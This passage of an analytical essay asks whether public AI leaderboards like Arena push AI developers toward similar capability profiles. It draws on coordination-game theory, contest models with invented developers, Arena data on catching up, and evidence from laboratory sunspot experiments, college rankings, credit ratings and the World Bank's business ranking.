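All of these results depend on the assumption that having choices close together adds nothing to the total payoff. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) drops this assumption and compares two quantities. The equilibrium degree of coordination is how strongly each party wants to match the others, which is *r* in Morris and Shin's model. The socially optimal degree is how strongly they would have to want this for their choices to produce the highest total payoff, given that they can't pool their private knowledge. In Morris and Shin's model the optimal degree is zero, so any extra weight the parties put on the public score in order to match one another is too much.

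In Angeletos and Pavan's main contrasting case, a model of investment, each investor's return rises with the amount that everyone invests. If *a* is the strength of this spillover, the degree of coordination is *a* in equilibrium, but the optimal degree is 2*a* because investors ignore the benefit they bring to others. With α at 1, β at 10 and *a* at 0.4, accuracy alone would warrant a weight of 0.09 on the public score, investors give it 0.14 in equilibrium, and the best weight would be 0.33. Investors therefore give the score too little weight, even though they give it more than its accuracy alone warrants. In this model, a more precise public score always helps.

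For AI developers, the answer would depend on why they want to act alike. If Harrow's spending on coding leads toolmakers to improve products that Linden also uses, the investment model is the better guide. If investors merely punish the manager whose choices differ most from the others', Morris and Shin's model is better. Angeletos and Pavan also find that more shared information always raises competing firms' total profits when they compete on price but not when they compete on quantity. Higher total profits don't necessarily make customers better off.

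### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Svensson's defence of publication relies on central banks knowing more than private parties. But an AI developer with its own tests and records of how customers use its models could easily know more about their needs than a public exam shows. That makes the harmful range, where the public score is less than an eighth as precise as private information, more plausible than it is for central banks. Arena, though, has votes comparing hundreds of companies' models, which a single developer would find hard to match privately. Its rankings may therefore be more precise than internal tests about how models compare, but less precise about what Harrow's own customers need.

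Arena's published margins of error show how precisely the site has measured its voters' preferences. The value of α also depends on how far those preferences are from quality, so the margins alone aren't enough to determine it. More votes would narrow the margins but wouldn't bring voters' preferences closer to quality.

The errors in public scores and in developers' private knowledge are also unlikely to be independent. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for a tamper-resistant leaderboard, describes companies that run internal evaluations and submit only the versions that score well. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many variants on Arena and published only the best. A developer that chooses among its models this way has private knowledge that contains some of Arena's errors. This resembles the example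 in which Morris and colleagues found that a more accurate public signal could do harm.

The model also treats β as fixed, but developers decide how much to spend on internal tests. Morris and Shin observe that people have less reason to acquire private information if they will give it little weight. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) models people who choose what to learn at a cost, and finds that public information can then reduce welfare even when *r* is below one half. But *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) finds that more precise public information always improves the welfare people are guaranteed in the worst case.

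*r* is the least certain number. Raman and colleagues found that some developers' capability profiles differ persistently, which could mean that *r* is small, or that the best profile differs from company to company. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that companies gain only by coming first on some leaderboard, not by being close to rivals. In that case, any move towards what the leaderboard measures would be a reward effect. If developers would rather be different, *r* is negative, and they give the public score less weight than its accuracy warrants. With α at 1, β at 10 and *r* at −1, the weight is 0.05 instead of 0.09.

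Developers may also care about some rivals more than others. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) extends the model to networks and finds that the most central parties react most strongly to public information. A company that has to stay compatible with many others would then follow a ranking more closely than one with its own niche.

Finally, the model has a single θ. If Harrow's customers are novelists and Linden's are banks, the best share to spend on coding differs between the two, and Harrow learns little about its own best choice from an accurate ranking for banks.

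## When competition for rank makes developers similar and when it does not

In the coin-toss game and in Morris and Shin's model, nobody pays Harrow for its place on the list. If somebody does pay for rank, developers have a reason to follow the category weights, which are the shares of the overall score that come from coding, writing and other kinds of task. On Arena, the weights depend on what visitors ask, while the operator of a combined benchmark chooses them. The weights may not match what users need. In the simulated market of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), for example, the benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than the average consumer does.

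How much a developer gains from a high rank is a separate question. Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Strategic Evaluation* that leaderboard performance leads directly to market position and investment, but they don't measure this effect.

### Paying for wins

Raman and colleagues built a theory in which each developer wants to win as many comparisons as it can at the lowest cost. A developer decides how much to spend on each category, and its production function determines how much capability this buys. If Harrow leads Linden by *z* in some category, the Bradley–Terry formula gives its chance of winning a comparison there, written σ(*z*). With two developers and two categories, Harrow's payoff is

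*w*₁σ(*z*₁) + *w*₂σ(*z*₂) − cost,

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. With more developers, Harrow's win rate is an average over its rivals. What users need does not appear anywhere in the formula.

An invented example shows how strongly the weights can steer effort. Suppose Harrow and Linden are equally skilled, spending *x* on a category produces a capability of log(1 + *x*), and each unit of spending costs 1/20. When the two are level, an extra unit of weighted capability raises a company's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Each company therefore spends until *w*/4 × 1/(1 + *x*) = 1/20, or 1 + *x* = 5*w*, where *w* is the category's weight. If coding and writing have equal weights, both companies spend 1.5 on each. If the operator changes the weights to 0.7 for coding and 0.3 for writing, both spend 2.5 on coding and 0.5 on writing. Coding's share of the budget rises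 from a half to five sixths, even if the operator chose the new weights at random.

Harrow favors coding here because of the reward for winning, not to coordinate with Linden. Even if Harrow were certain that Linden had ignored the new weights and still spent 1.5 on each category, Harrow would spend about 2.4 on coding and 0.4 on writing. In the coin-toss game, by contrast, Harrow moved to coding only because it expected Linden to be there. If nobody rewarded wins, the weights would make no difference.

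A public signal also can't help the companies choose between equilibria in this example, because there is only one. The two win rates always add up to 1, so apart from costs, one company's gain is the other's loss. If such a game had two equilibria, Harrow's choices in both would be best replies to the same choice by Linden. But returns to spending diminish so quickly here that Harrow has only one best reply to anything Linden does, so the two equilibria would have to be the same. There is still only one equilibrium with more developers, since each pair still divides a fixed amount. Raman and colleagues write that evaluation "coordinates developers", but their theory describes a common reward to which each developer would respond on its own.

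Their theory also assumes that a developer's reward depends on its win rate, not its rank. When customers consider only the top three, small leads become much more valuable, which can leave developers with no stable choice. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers in which returns to spending don't diminish and small leads decide most comparisons. If the developers are level, each gains by spending a little more. If one is ahead and the other has spent nothing, the one behind gains by spending enough to overtake it.

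### When skills differ

Raman and colleagues prove that when developers have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they all make the same choices. If the functions are nearly identical, so are the developers' capability profiles, provided that small changes in skill don't cause large changes in spending. Developers whose skills differ enough may specialise instead.

In one example from Raman and colleagues, Harrow gets a capability of log(1 + *x*) from spending *x* on coding, but only a quarter as much from spending *x* on writing. Linden's skills are the reverse. The categories have equal weights, and each unit of spending costs 1/18. They state that it is an equilibrium for Harrow to spend 1 on coding and nothing on writing, and for Linden to do the opposite.

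This can be checked by hand. Harrow's coding capability is log 2 and Linden's is 0, so Harrow wins coding comparisons at odds of 2 to 1, or two thirds of the time. Extra capability raises the chance of winning, *p*, at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 2/9. Coding has half the weight, so Harrow's overall win rate rises at half that rate, or 1/9. Extra spending raises capability at a rate of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The marginal gain from spending on coding is therefore 1/18, which equals the cost.

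In writing, Harrow wins a third of the time, so the rate is again 2/9. It has spent nothing there, and its first unit of spending would raise capability at a rate of one quarter. The gain is ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36, half the cost. Harrow therefore has no reason to change its spending in either category, and because returns diminish, a larger change would not help either. The same calculation applies to Linden.

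Harrow and Linden specialise in different fields because of comparative advantage, which depends on the ratio between each developer's skills. Harrow is four times as good at coding as at writing, while Linden is a quarter as good at coding as at writing, so Harrow's ratio is 16 times Linden's. In this family of examples, complete specialisation requires that number to be at least (1 + *s*₁)(1 + *s*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the amounts the two developers spend on their specialities. Here the threshold is 2 × 2 = 4. Doubling Harrow's skill in both fields would make it a stronger developer but leave the 16 unchanged, because its relative skills would stay the same.

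The next table uses the same example but changes only each company's skill in its weaker field. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the companies' lists of capabilities. It is 1 if their capabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no strengths in common.

| Skill in weaker field, compared with stronger | Spending on stronger field | Spending on weaker field | Similarity of profiles |
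|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The companies specialise completely until each is half as good in its weaker field as in its stronger one. As the skill difference narrows further, their profiles quickly become similar, and at 10% they are almost indistinguishable, even though the ranking and its rewards are the same in every row.

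Developers with different skills can still end up with similar profiles. In another of Raman and colleagues' examples, coding has a weight of 0.65 and writing 0.35, and each developer can spend on two inputs, say staff and data. Harrow's staff mainly improve its coding and its data mainly improves its writing, while for Linden it is the other way round. In equilibrium Harrow spends only on staff and Linden only on data, so both mainly improve their coding. Harrow ends up with capabilities of 0.326 in coding and 0.022 in writing, and Linden with 0.292 and 0.021, which makes the similarity of their profiles greater than 0.9999.

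This result depends a good deal on the weights. If coding and writing counted equally, Linden would divide its spending about evenly between the inputs, and the similarity would fall to about 0.89. The example also shows that similar profiles don't prove developers have copied each other's methods, since Harrow and Linden could have kept theirs entirely secret.

### Strong and weak competitors

*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models a market without comparative advantage. A developer entering the market divides a fixed total of value among tasks and can trade value on one task for value on another, one for one. Users choose a model separately for each task, with some errors, and the developer wants its model chosen as often as possible.

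Suppose the existing model has a value of 5 on each of two tasks. An entrant with a total of 8 could put 4 on each and win 27% of the time. If it put all 8 on one task, it would win that task 95% of the time and the other about 1%. That averages 48%, so it does better by specialising. An entrant with a total of 12 could win 73% of the time by putting 6 on each task, but only about 50% by putting everything on one. While a model is behind its rival, each improvement raises its win rate by more than the last, and once it is ahead, by less. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a strong enough entrant always spreads its value so that it wins equally often on every task. Competition for wins can therefore produce generalists at the top of the market and specialists lower down.

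They also consider two developers who each make a small improvement to an existing model, and find that both always choose to improve the same task. If Harrow wins 73% of coding comparisons and Linden wins 27%, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.20 for both. If they are level in writing, it is 0.25 for both, so each gains more from improving at writing, even though Harrow is ahead in coding. The same symmetry holds in Raman and colleagues' theory when there are two developers, but there an improvement can cost one developer more than the other, which can lead them to improve different tasks.

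The result would change under the "weighted winrate" that Donahue and Raghavan propose, which multiplies the chance of winning by the value of the answer. An entrant would then concentrate entirely on a single task. An operator could estimate the weighted winrate by asking voters to rate the answers as well as choose between them. When Donahue and Raghavan tested the idea on scores from an existing benchmark, a cap of 10 points per task made the difference between the two rewards' effects smaller. With 120 points to distribute over 13 tasks, an entrant seeking wins scored between about 6 and 10 on every task, while one seeking the weighted winrate scored 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other.

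An experiment in *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) also found that specialising can reduce the traffic an AI system receives. A router, a program that assigns each request to an AI system, divided traffic among several systems, and a specialist then replaced one generalist. A web-search specialist kept at most 94% of the generalist's traffic when the router used a fixed formula, and 63% when it had learned how to divide the requests. A mathematics specialist kept only 21% and 13%, respectively. The loss depended heavily on how broadly useful the speciality was.

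Developers can aim at category weights only if they know roughly what the test contains. Truong and colleagues prove that when the set of tasks is fixed and published, a developer has no reason to improve on anything outside it, however important. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden set, the developer does best to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, with more attention to the more likely ones. Their theory covers only one developer and doesn't address similarity, but two developers who guessed differently about the hidden tasks would presumably prepare differently.

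Secrecy works less well as the evaluator publishes the tasks it has used. In the repeated version of their theory, Truong and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss to society that grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *F* is the number that exist. If there are 1,000 possible tasks and the evaluator reveals ten each month, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten months and 50% after a hundred.

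### Levels and profiles

The data on real developers cover both overall levels and capability profiles, which an average score does not separate. In the table, Marlow is a third invented developer.

| Developer | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 1500 | 1460 | 1480 |
| Linden | 1470 | 1490 | 1480 |
| Marlow | 1400 | 1360 | 1380 |

Harrow and Linden have the same average score but opposite strengths. Harrow and Marlow are 100 points apart on average, but each is 40 points better at coding than at writing, so their profiles match. If Marlow gained 100 points in both categories, it would catch up with Harrow without changing its profile. If Harrow improved its writing while Linden improved its coding, the two could remain tied throughout as their profiles became the same.

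The difference matters to customers. On Arena's scale, voters would prefer Harrow's answers to Linden's about 54% of the time in coding and 46% in writing. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that organisations can weight the categories to fit their own work. A software company could then compare the two on their coding scores, which the tied averages hide.

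*The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives weak evidence that real models' strengths differ. Across 21 language models and 16 benchmarks, the best combination of models and repeated attempts did much better than a single model answering once, but part of that gain comes from the repeated attempts.

### Profiles on Arena

Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organisations. They used the eight of Arena's 28 categories with ratings available since 2024, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and English. At each date, they represented each developer by its highest-rated model. They then subtracted the developer's general level and the category's general level from each score. The remainder shows where the developer was unusually strong or weak.

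They compared developers' remainders in pairs and found an average similarity of −0.048. When they shuffled the developers at random within each category, the average was −0.051. They conclude there is little evidence of a common capability profile.

This average is weak evidence, though, because the method almost fixes it in advance. The remainders in each category add up to zero across developers, so if *n* developers have equally pronounced profiles, their average similarity must be −1/(*n* − 1). For 21 developers that is −0.05, and shuffling doesn't change it. If the whole industry shifted from writing to coding, the shift would show up in the category levels, which Raman and colleagues subtract. The comparison therefore can't rule out an industry-wide shift, which is the change a common target would most likely cause.

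The size of the remainders is more informative because it measures how far developers differ from the industry's typical profile. It grew at first and later shrank, both among developers present in every quarter and among all developers. Developers' profiles therefore became more alike later in the period, though they are not identical.

Some differences lasted. In 29 of 104 developer-category combinations, the remainder kept the same sign in every quarter. For example, Anthropic's models were always relatively weak in English, and Cohere's were always relatively strong in creative writing. If the signs had changed at random each quarter, fewer than one combination would have been this consistent. Part of the consistency probably arises because a developer can keep the same top model for several quarters, but a lasting comparative advantage would also produce it.

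Raman and colleagues also found groups of developers with similar strengths. Google and Meta were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations but relatively poor at coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were both strong in following instructions and in longer queries, but weak in English. All these companies could see the same rankings, so a common target alone doesn't explain why the two pairs differed.

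### Catching up

Raman and colleagues studied how developers respond to their weaknesses by examining 106 occasions when one of 12 developers changed its top-rated model. For every 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by 4.8 points more. This catch-up coefficient of 0.48 has a margin of error from about 0.25 to 0.71. The estimate was positive for ten of the 12 developers.

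A coefficient of this size doesn't mean that the gaps will close. The calculation includes a separate usual rate of improvement for each developer in each category, so a developer that has fallen unusually far behind in mathematics may only be returning to its usual distance from the leader. Developers can therefore catch up in this way and still have lasting strengths and weaknesses. If every developer closed every gap, all the profiles would become the same.

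Raman and colleagues then separated the effect of the old model's score from that of the best rival's. Developers improved most where their own models had been weak. A stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The estimated effect of each point in the rival's score was −0.08, with a margin of error from about −0.31 to 0.15. If developers had chosen their targets by looking at where the best rival excelled, the effect should have been positive. The estimate gives no sign of this, though it isn't precise enough to rule out a modest positive effect.

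Models' overall scores on Arena have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, while the gap to the 20th shrank by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Some of this could happen merely because the list became longer, since the 10th-best of many models is usually closer to the best than the 10th-best of a few. Raman and colleagues checked that the crowding was not only due to companies listing several versions of the same model. The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the number within 200 points rose to 1.4 times. These counts don't show how much of the crowding is due to more companies joining the list.

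Usage on OpenRouter also spread out. Raman and colleagues measured this with an "effective number" of developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but they count as only 1.9 if one has 70% of the traffic and the others have 10% each. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose to 2.7 times its starting value, and the effective number of models rose to 2.4 times. Customers might spread their traffic because models have different strengths, or because models are so alike that customers choose by price. OpenRouter handles only part of all AI use, and automatic routers choose some of the models used on it.

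### Other explanations

A ranking could produce these patterns, but so could regression to the mean. Suppose chance variation in the votes leaves the mathematics score of Harrow's old model 10 points too low. Its measured gap to the leader is then 10 points too large, and so is the next model's measured improvement, even if nobody at Harrow worked on mathematics.

Raman and colleagues corrected for this and also measured how large a false effect chance could produce. They divided 116,257 Arena votes into random halves, calculated each model's rating from both, and treated the difference as an improvement. Chance alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, and their correction formula predicted 0.14, both well below 0.48. The votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but luck in voting is unlikely to account for most of the catching up.

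Luck can also affect the model itself. A poor batch of training data might make one model weak in mathematics, and its successor would then return to the developer's usual standard even if the developer ignored the rankings. The test would not detect this kind of luck, because the weakness would appear in both halves of the votes. The small number of releases, about nine per developer, also makes catching up look stronger than it is, because any release below the developer's own average has to be balanced by others above it.

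Developers also learn from the same published research, and a technique that works for one may help those who lag the most. They can buy training data from the same suppliers, or train their models on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Any of these could bring levels together, and perhaps profiles too, even without a public ranking. Raman and colleagues do not test these explanations. Widespread distillation from the leader would probably make developers improve most where the leader was strong, so the estimate of −0.08 is slight evidence against it as the main cause. Developers who learn from several different models might not show that pattern.

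The effect of shared suppliers is harder to assess. The catch-up calculation removes any improvement that all developers made in the same category and quarter. This removes part of a supplier's effect, but it would also remove part of a ranking's effect if the ranking led every developer to focus on coding at once.

Developers could raise their Arena scores by preparing for particular tests, without a comparable gain in quality. Chen, Zhang and Hardt have modelled this kind of preparation separately. Raman and colleagues caution that differences between Arena profiles may not lead to meaningful differences for users. They also explain that causes are especially hard to identify because competition and model development change together. All eight categories had public ratings throughout the study period, so the data include no unranked category for comparison.

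## Evidence from colleges, bonds, countries and the laboratory

Researchers in other fields have found or created the kind of comparison that the Arena data lack. Some gave people an announcement that everyone knew was random. Others found colleges or bonds whose underlying facts stayed the same while the presentation or legal standing of their ratings changed. Each comparison rules out some explanations, but most leave more than one.

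The studies also differ in whether they concern a ranking's audience (students, investors and customers) or those it ranks (colleges, firms and governments). AI developers are mainly in the second group, but they are also part of the audience when they read a leaderboard to guess what their rivals will do.

### An announcement with no content

An information effect is easiest to rule out in a laboratory, where an experimenter can make a signal random and tell everyone so. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, reported the first direct evidence that such a signal can affect a market. Their subjects traded in a market with two equilibria, one with high prices and one with low prices, and a random announcement pointed to one of them. The announcement always influenced the outcome in a call market, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's, but only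 occasionally in a double auction, where traders can see bids and offers as they come in. For the announcement to have an effect, traders also had to share an understanding of what it meant.

Traders who can see what other traders are doing have less need for a random announcement to predict their behavior. AI developers are partly in this position, since they see their rivals' releases, research papers and job advertisements. But they usually can't see a rival's training project until it is finished, and by then they may have committed their own budgets.

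Duffy and Fisher first trained their subjects to follow the announcement. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, obtained the same kind of result without training, in a simpler game. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. Each earns 200 euro cents minus one fiftieth of the squared difference between their numbers. They both earn the full 200 if they match on any number, so every number is an equilibrium. The safest choice is 50, which guarantees at least 150 cents because the other player can be at most 50 away. A player who chooses 0 could earn nothing. Students in Berlin played 80 rounds in groups of six, paired at random within their group each round.

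Without a signal, all six groups settled on 50. In another version, the computer showed both players the same random number, either 0 or 100, and all six groups learned to choose that number. In the last ten rounds, their choices were on average 49.8 away from 50, out of a possible 50. The players knew how the computer generated the signal and that it had no effect on their payoffs.

Fehr and colleagues then varied what information each player saw. In the table, a group counts as settled if at least four of its six players used the same strategy, within 3 points, in rounds 70 to 79.

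| What the players saw | Groups | Settled on 50 | Followed the signal at least partway | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6 | 6 | – | 0.8 |
| One public signal | 6 | 0 | 6 | 46.7 |
| One common signal, which each player had a 90% chance of seeing | 6 | 4 | 2 | 13.9 |
| Private signals that matched 90.5% of the time | 6 | 3 | 2 | 17.3 |
| Private signals that matched 62.5% of the time | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |
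| One public signal and one private signal each | 12 | 1 | 7 | 31.6 |

When each player had only a 90% chance of seeing the common signal, its influence mostly disappeared. Players who saw it had to consider that their partner might not have, and four of the six groups went back to 50. Six groups is a small sample, but the result supports the theoretical point that a signal must be public as well as prominent.

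When the private signals usually matched, two groups responded to them by choosing numbers near 10 or 90, although players ignore such signals in every equilibrium of this game. This mistake cost little. If a partner always chooses the number in his own signal, the best reply to a signal of 0 is 9.5, and choosing 0 instead costs less than 2 cents a round. When the signals matched only 62.5% of the time, the same mistake cost 28 cents, and every group learned to ignore the signals.

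In the last version, each player saw a random private number beside the public one. Only five of the 12 groups fully followed the public signal, and four never settled on a common strategy. Competing benchmarks should likewise weaken one another's influence on developers.

This experiment isolates the coordination effect almost completely, because the players had no quality to learn about and nobody paid them for a rank. But they played 80 rounds and saw their partner's choice after each one. Groups with one public signal typically settled on a common rule within about five rounds. Groups that also had private signals but still followed the public one took about 22. The developers in Raman and colleagues' data each changed their top model about nine times in two and a half years, so they have had far fewer chances to learn such a rule.

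### When players have reasons to ignore the signal

The students in Berlin gave up only some safety by following the signal. But Harrow might know that it is better suited to writing, which would give it a reason to resist a list that puts coding first. Battiston and Harrison (2022) gave their subjects such a reason in *Believe it or Not*.

Players in groups of four each chose red or blue. At the start of every round, an experimenter drew a ball from an urn of two red and two blue balls, and all the screens in the room turned that colour. The computer then split $5 at random between red and blue, separately for each player, and showed the result only to that player. Players earned the amount assigned to the colour they chose, plus $5 for every other group member who chose the same colour. On average, each player would earn $11.50 if all four looked only at their private amounts, and $17.50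 if all four followed the screen.

Thirty groups played 80 rounds. At first, players chose the screen's colour half the time, as they would by chance, but by the end they did so about 90% of the time. Their private amounts came to matter less. Players with the full $5 on red chose red 86% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 61% in the last 20. If they had ignored the private amount, they would have chosen red about 50% of the time. The groups could have coordinated by always choosing red, but in the last 20 rounds no group chose either colour more than 76% of the time, while 26 of the 30 followed the screen more often than that.

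Of the laboratory results, this one is the most relevant to developers with private knowledge, because the players knowingly passed up the option that suited them better. But the experimenters deliberately made matching worthwhile, paying $15 for matching all three of the others and never more than $5 in private amounts. In the notation used earlier for Harrow and Linden, *g* was large. The result shows that people will follow an empty signal against their private interests when they gain enough from matching, but not how much AI developers gain. The private amounts also differ from internal tests of quality, because players could learn from them only what suited themselves, not what was best for everyone.

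After every 20 rounds, most groups saw a summary that included what they would have earned if everybody had followed the screen. Five groups saw summaries without this hint, and they followed the screen 6 percentage points less often than the groups in the basic version. Battiston and Harrison treat this as strong evidence that the hint mattered, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

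They also varied what players learned about one another. In the first 20 rounds, players who heard how many members of their group had chosen red in the previous round followed the screen 23 percentage points less often than players who saw only one other member's last choice. Battiston and Harrison suggest that news about other people's behaviour draws attention away from the signal, which would fit Duffy and Fisher's double auction. However, players who learned nothing about the others also followed the screen slightly less often than those who saw one member's choice. By the last 20 rounds, the groups with fuller information followed the screen nearly as often as those in the basic version.

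An empty signal can also lead people to an outcome that is worse for all of them. Siebert and Yang (2017), in *Discoordination and Miscoordination Caused by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, used a three-player game in which the highest payoff requires everyone to take a risk. A random signal pointed to either the risky choice or the safe one. When it pointed more often to the safe choice, some groups came to follow it, and so earned the lower payoff whenever it pointed that way. In the simulated economy of Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, subjects earned more when employment was high, but some groups still coordinated on announcements that had nothing to do with productivity. Other groups seemed to settle permanently at high or low employment.

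This influence has a limit. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Beugnot and colleagues in which one equilibrium was both the best paid and the safest. Players showed no sign of coordinating on the signal. A random list would therefore probably not keep developers out of a field that was plainly more profitable and no riskier than the alternatives.

### Colleges and law schools

Influential rankings that everyone knows to be random are hard to find outside the laboratory. The nearest substitute is a ranking whose presentation changes while the facts behind it stay the same. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found one in the U.S. News & World Report college rankings, which numbered some colleges by rank and listed others alphabetically. The magazine also printed data on the alphabetical group and explained its method, so a determined reader could have worked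 out those colleges' ranks.

Luca and Smith found that when the magazine printed the ranks, moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications, or 200 more for a college that usually received 20,000. When the magazine listed the colleges alphabetically, their underlying rank had no effect on applications.

The study shows that the printed order influenced students beyond the data itself, but not that students were coordinating. Few 17-year-olds will calculate a weighted average of a college's statistics, so they may have learned something about quality from the printed rank that they would otherwise have missed, which would be an information effect. They may also have wanted a degree that other people would admire, and used the public ranks to identify one. To separate these two explanations, a researcher could tell some students the ranks in private and publish them to others.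 Whatever the students' reasons, the extra applications rewarded colleges for a higher rank.

Buyers of AI systems may resemble these students, since many lack the time to compare long tables of scores. Developers such as Harrow are different, because their engineers can sort a column of numbers themselves. A website that sorted the scores for them would teach them almost nothing about quality, but it could change what they expect customers and rivals to notice.

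*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) used interviews with administrators and staff to study how law schools responded to the same magazine's rankings. Their later book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), draws on more than 200 interviews. The magazine's formula combined reputation surveys with figures such as spending, entrants' test scores and graduates' employment. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores, and admissions officers gave the test more weight. Some schools admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes, because the formula left those students out. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate.

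Espeland and Sauder identify two ways in which the ranking became self-fulfilling or made schools more alike. First, people who knew little about a school could judge it in reputation surveys by its previous rank, and their answers then helped determine its next one. Second, the ranking converted different qualities into amounts of a single thing, a process they call commensuration. It placed a school that trained working adults for local practice on the same scale as a school that trained future professors. The first could rise only by becoming more like the second, at least in the respects that the formula counted.

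The deans already knew their own schools well, so they probably learned little about quality from the ranking, which makes law schools a better comparison for AI developers than the applicants are. Much of what the interviews describe is a reward effect, because students, employers, donors and university presidents all reacted to rank. Even administrators who thought the ranking a poor measure felt unable to ignore it while their competitors were pursuing it. Rank is relative, so a school that stands still will fall when others raise their scores, and these schools had to respond to their competitors to keep the rewards of rank. This resembles the coordination in the coin-toss game, but there Harrow and Linden gained from the match itself.

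Interviews are good evidence of how people understood their own decisions, but they cannot show what law schools would have done without a ranking. Business schools offer a rough comparison, because several well-known publications rank them by different methods. In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland argue that having several rankings weakens the influence of each one, because a school can point to the list that suits it. An AI developer with a middling place on Arena can likewise announce that it leads on a coding benchmark, so it has less reason to adopt the priorities of any one list.

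### Bonds and official standing

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Many American rules refer to these ratings, and some forbid certain institutions to hold bonds rated below "investment grade", the line that separates safer bonds from speculative ones. Only ratings from government-approved agencies count under these rules.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, studied what happened when an existing set of ratings gained this status. In February 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. Investors could already read DBRS's ratings, so the approval itself revealed nothing new about borrowers. Afterwards, the interest rates investors demanded moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. If DBRS rated a firm one notch better than the other agencies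 did, the firm's cost of borrowing fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a debt of $100 million.

The effect of DBRS's approval on interest rates came mainly from bonds that DBRS rated better than its competitors did. If approval had worked by making investors trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have raised rates just as its high ratings lowered them. The effect was also larger near the investment-grade line, where one more good rating could change who was allowed to buy. Both findings suggest that the effect came from the rules on who may hold a bond. An insurer newly allowed to hold a bond can buy it even if it expects no other investor to do the same.

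Kisgen and Strahan's study is therefore about the audience, and it mainly shows an effect of regulation, which acts as a reward for the ranked firms. Coordination may have added to this effect, since an investor free of any rule might pay more for a bond because regulated institutions will want to buy it later. The interest rates don't show how much of the change came from such investors. The result applies to AI where a law or a purchasing rule refers to a score. A high score could even be a disadvantage, as when it helps to bring a model under the AI Act's extra duties.

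Boot and Milbourn (2002), in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, explain how rules for some investors can coordinate all of them. In their model, a firm's behaviour depends on what it has to pay its lenders, and the lenders set their terms according to how they expect the firm to behave. They later published a version of the model with Schmeits.

Suppose each firm borrows 100. Three quarters of the firms are good and the rest are poor, but lenders cannot tell which is which. A good firm can choose a safe project, which returns 151, or a risky one, which returns 160 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. A poor firm has only the risky project. If lenders think good firms will choose the safe project, they expect to be repaid 95% of what they are owed, so they ask for 105.3. They ask for 125 if they think every firm will choose the risky project.

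| Repayment demanded | Good firm keeps from safe project | Good firm keeps on average from risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 105.3 | 45.7 | 43.8 |
| 125 | 26 | 28 |

In both cases a good firm does what its lenders expected. It plays safe in the first and takes the risk in the second, because a firm that fails repays nothing and so leaves its lenders with part of the loss.

If some lenders expect safety and others expect risk, the firm pays a mixture of the two rates. With these numbers, the good firm does better by playing safe once slightly more than half the money comes from lenders who expect safety. The other lenders can work this out, so they too lower their demands to 105.3. A rating can bring this about if enough pension funds and other institutions have to act on it. Boot and Milbourn note that American rules requiring institutions to act on ratings go back to 1936. They add that a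 rating agency considering a downgrade will often warn the firm first, and the firm can promise steps to protect its rating.

This coordination effect involves both the audience and those being ranked. The rating changes what lenders expect of the firm and of one another, and the firm then behaves accordingly. This can happen without changing anyone's opinion of how many firms are good or what their projects would return. Boot and Milbourn find support in the mixed evidence on whether share prices react to rating changes, since their theory allows a rating to be important without containing much news. But we would also expect mixed evidence if many ratings repeated old news and had no other effect.

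The model depends on a large group of investors committed to one rating. As far as the evidence shows, AI has few such buyers, and most of the computer scientists Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed chose models on other people's advice. A large public purchaser that bought only from the top of one list could create such a group.

### Countries and the Ease of Doing Business

From the mid-2000s, the World Bank ranked countries by how easily small and medium-sized firms could start a business, trade abroad, enforce a contract and handle other regulations. Its Ease of Doing Business ranking eventually covered 190 economies and gave equal weight to ten indicators. In *The Power and Influence of Rating Agencies with Insights into Their Misuse*, Basu, a former chief economist of the Bank, and Sun asked why investors and governments took so much notice of the ranking when economists disagree about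 which regulations are good. They see the same puzzle in the response to Standard & Poor's downgrade of American government debt in August 2011. Analysts worldwide already had the relevant statistics, but the announcement still set off reactions far beyond the United States, and capital flowed out of most emerging economies.

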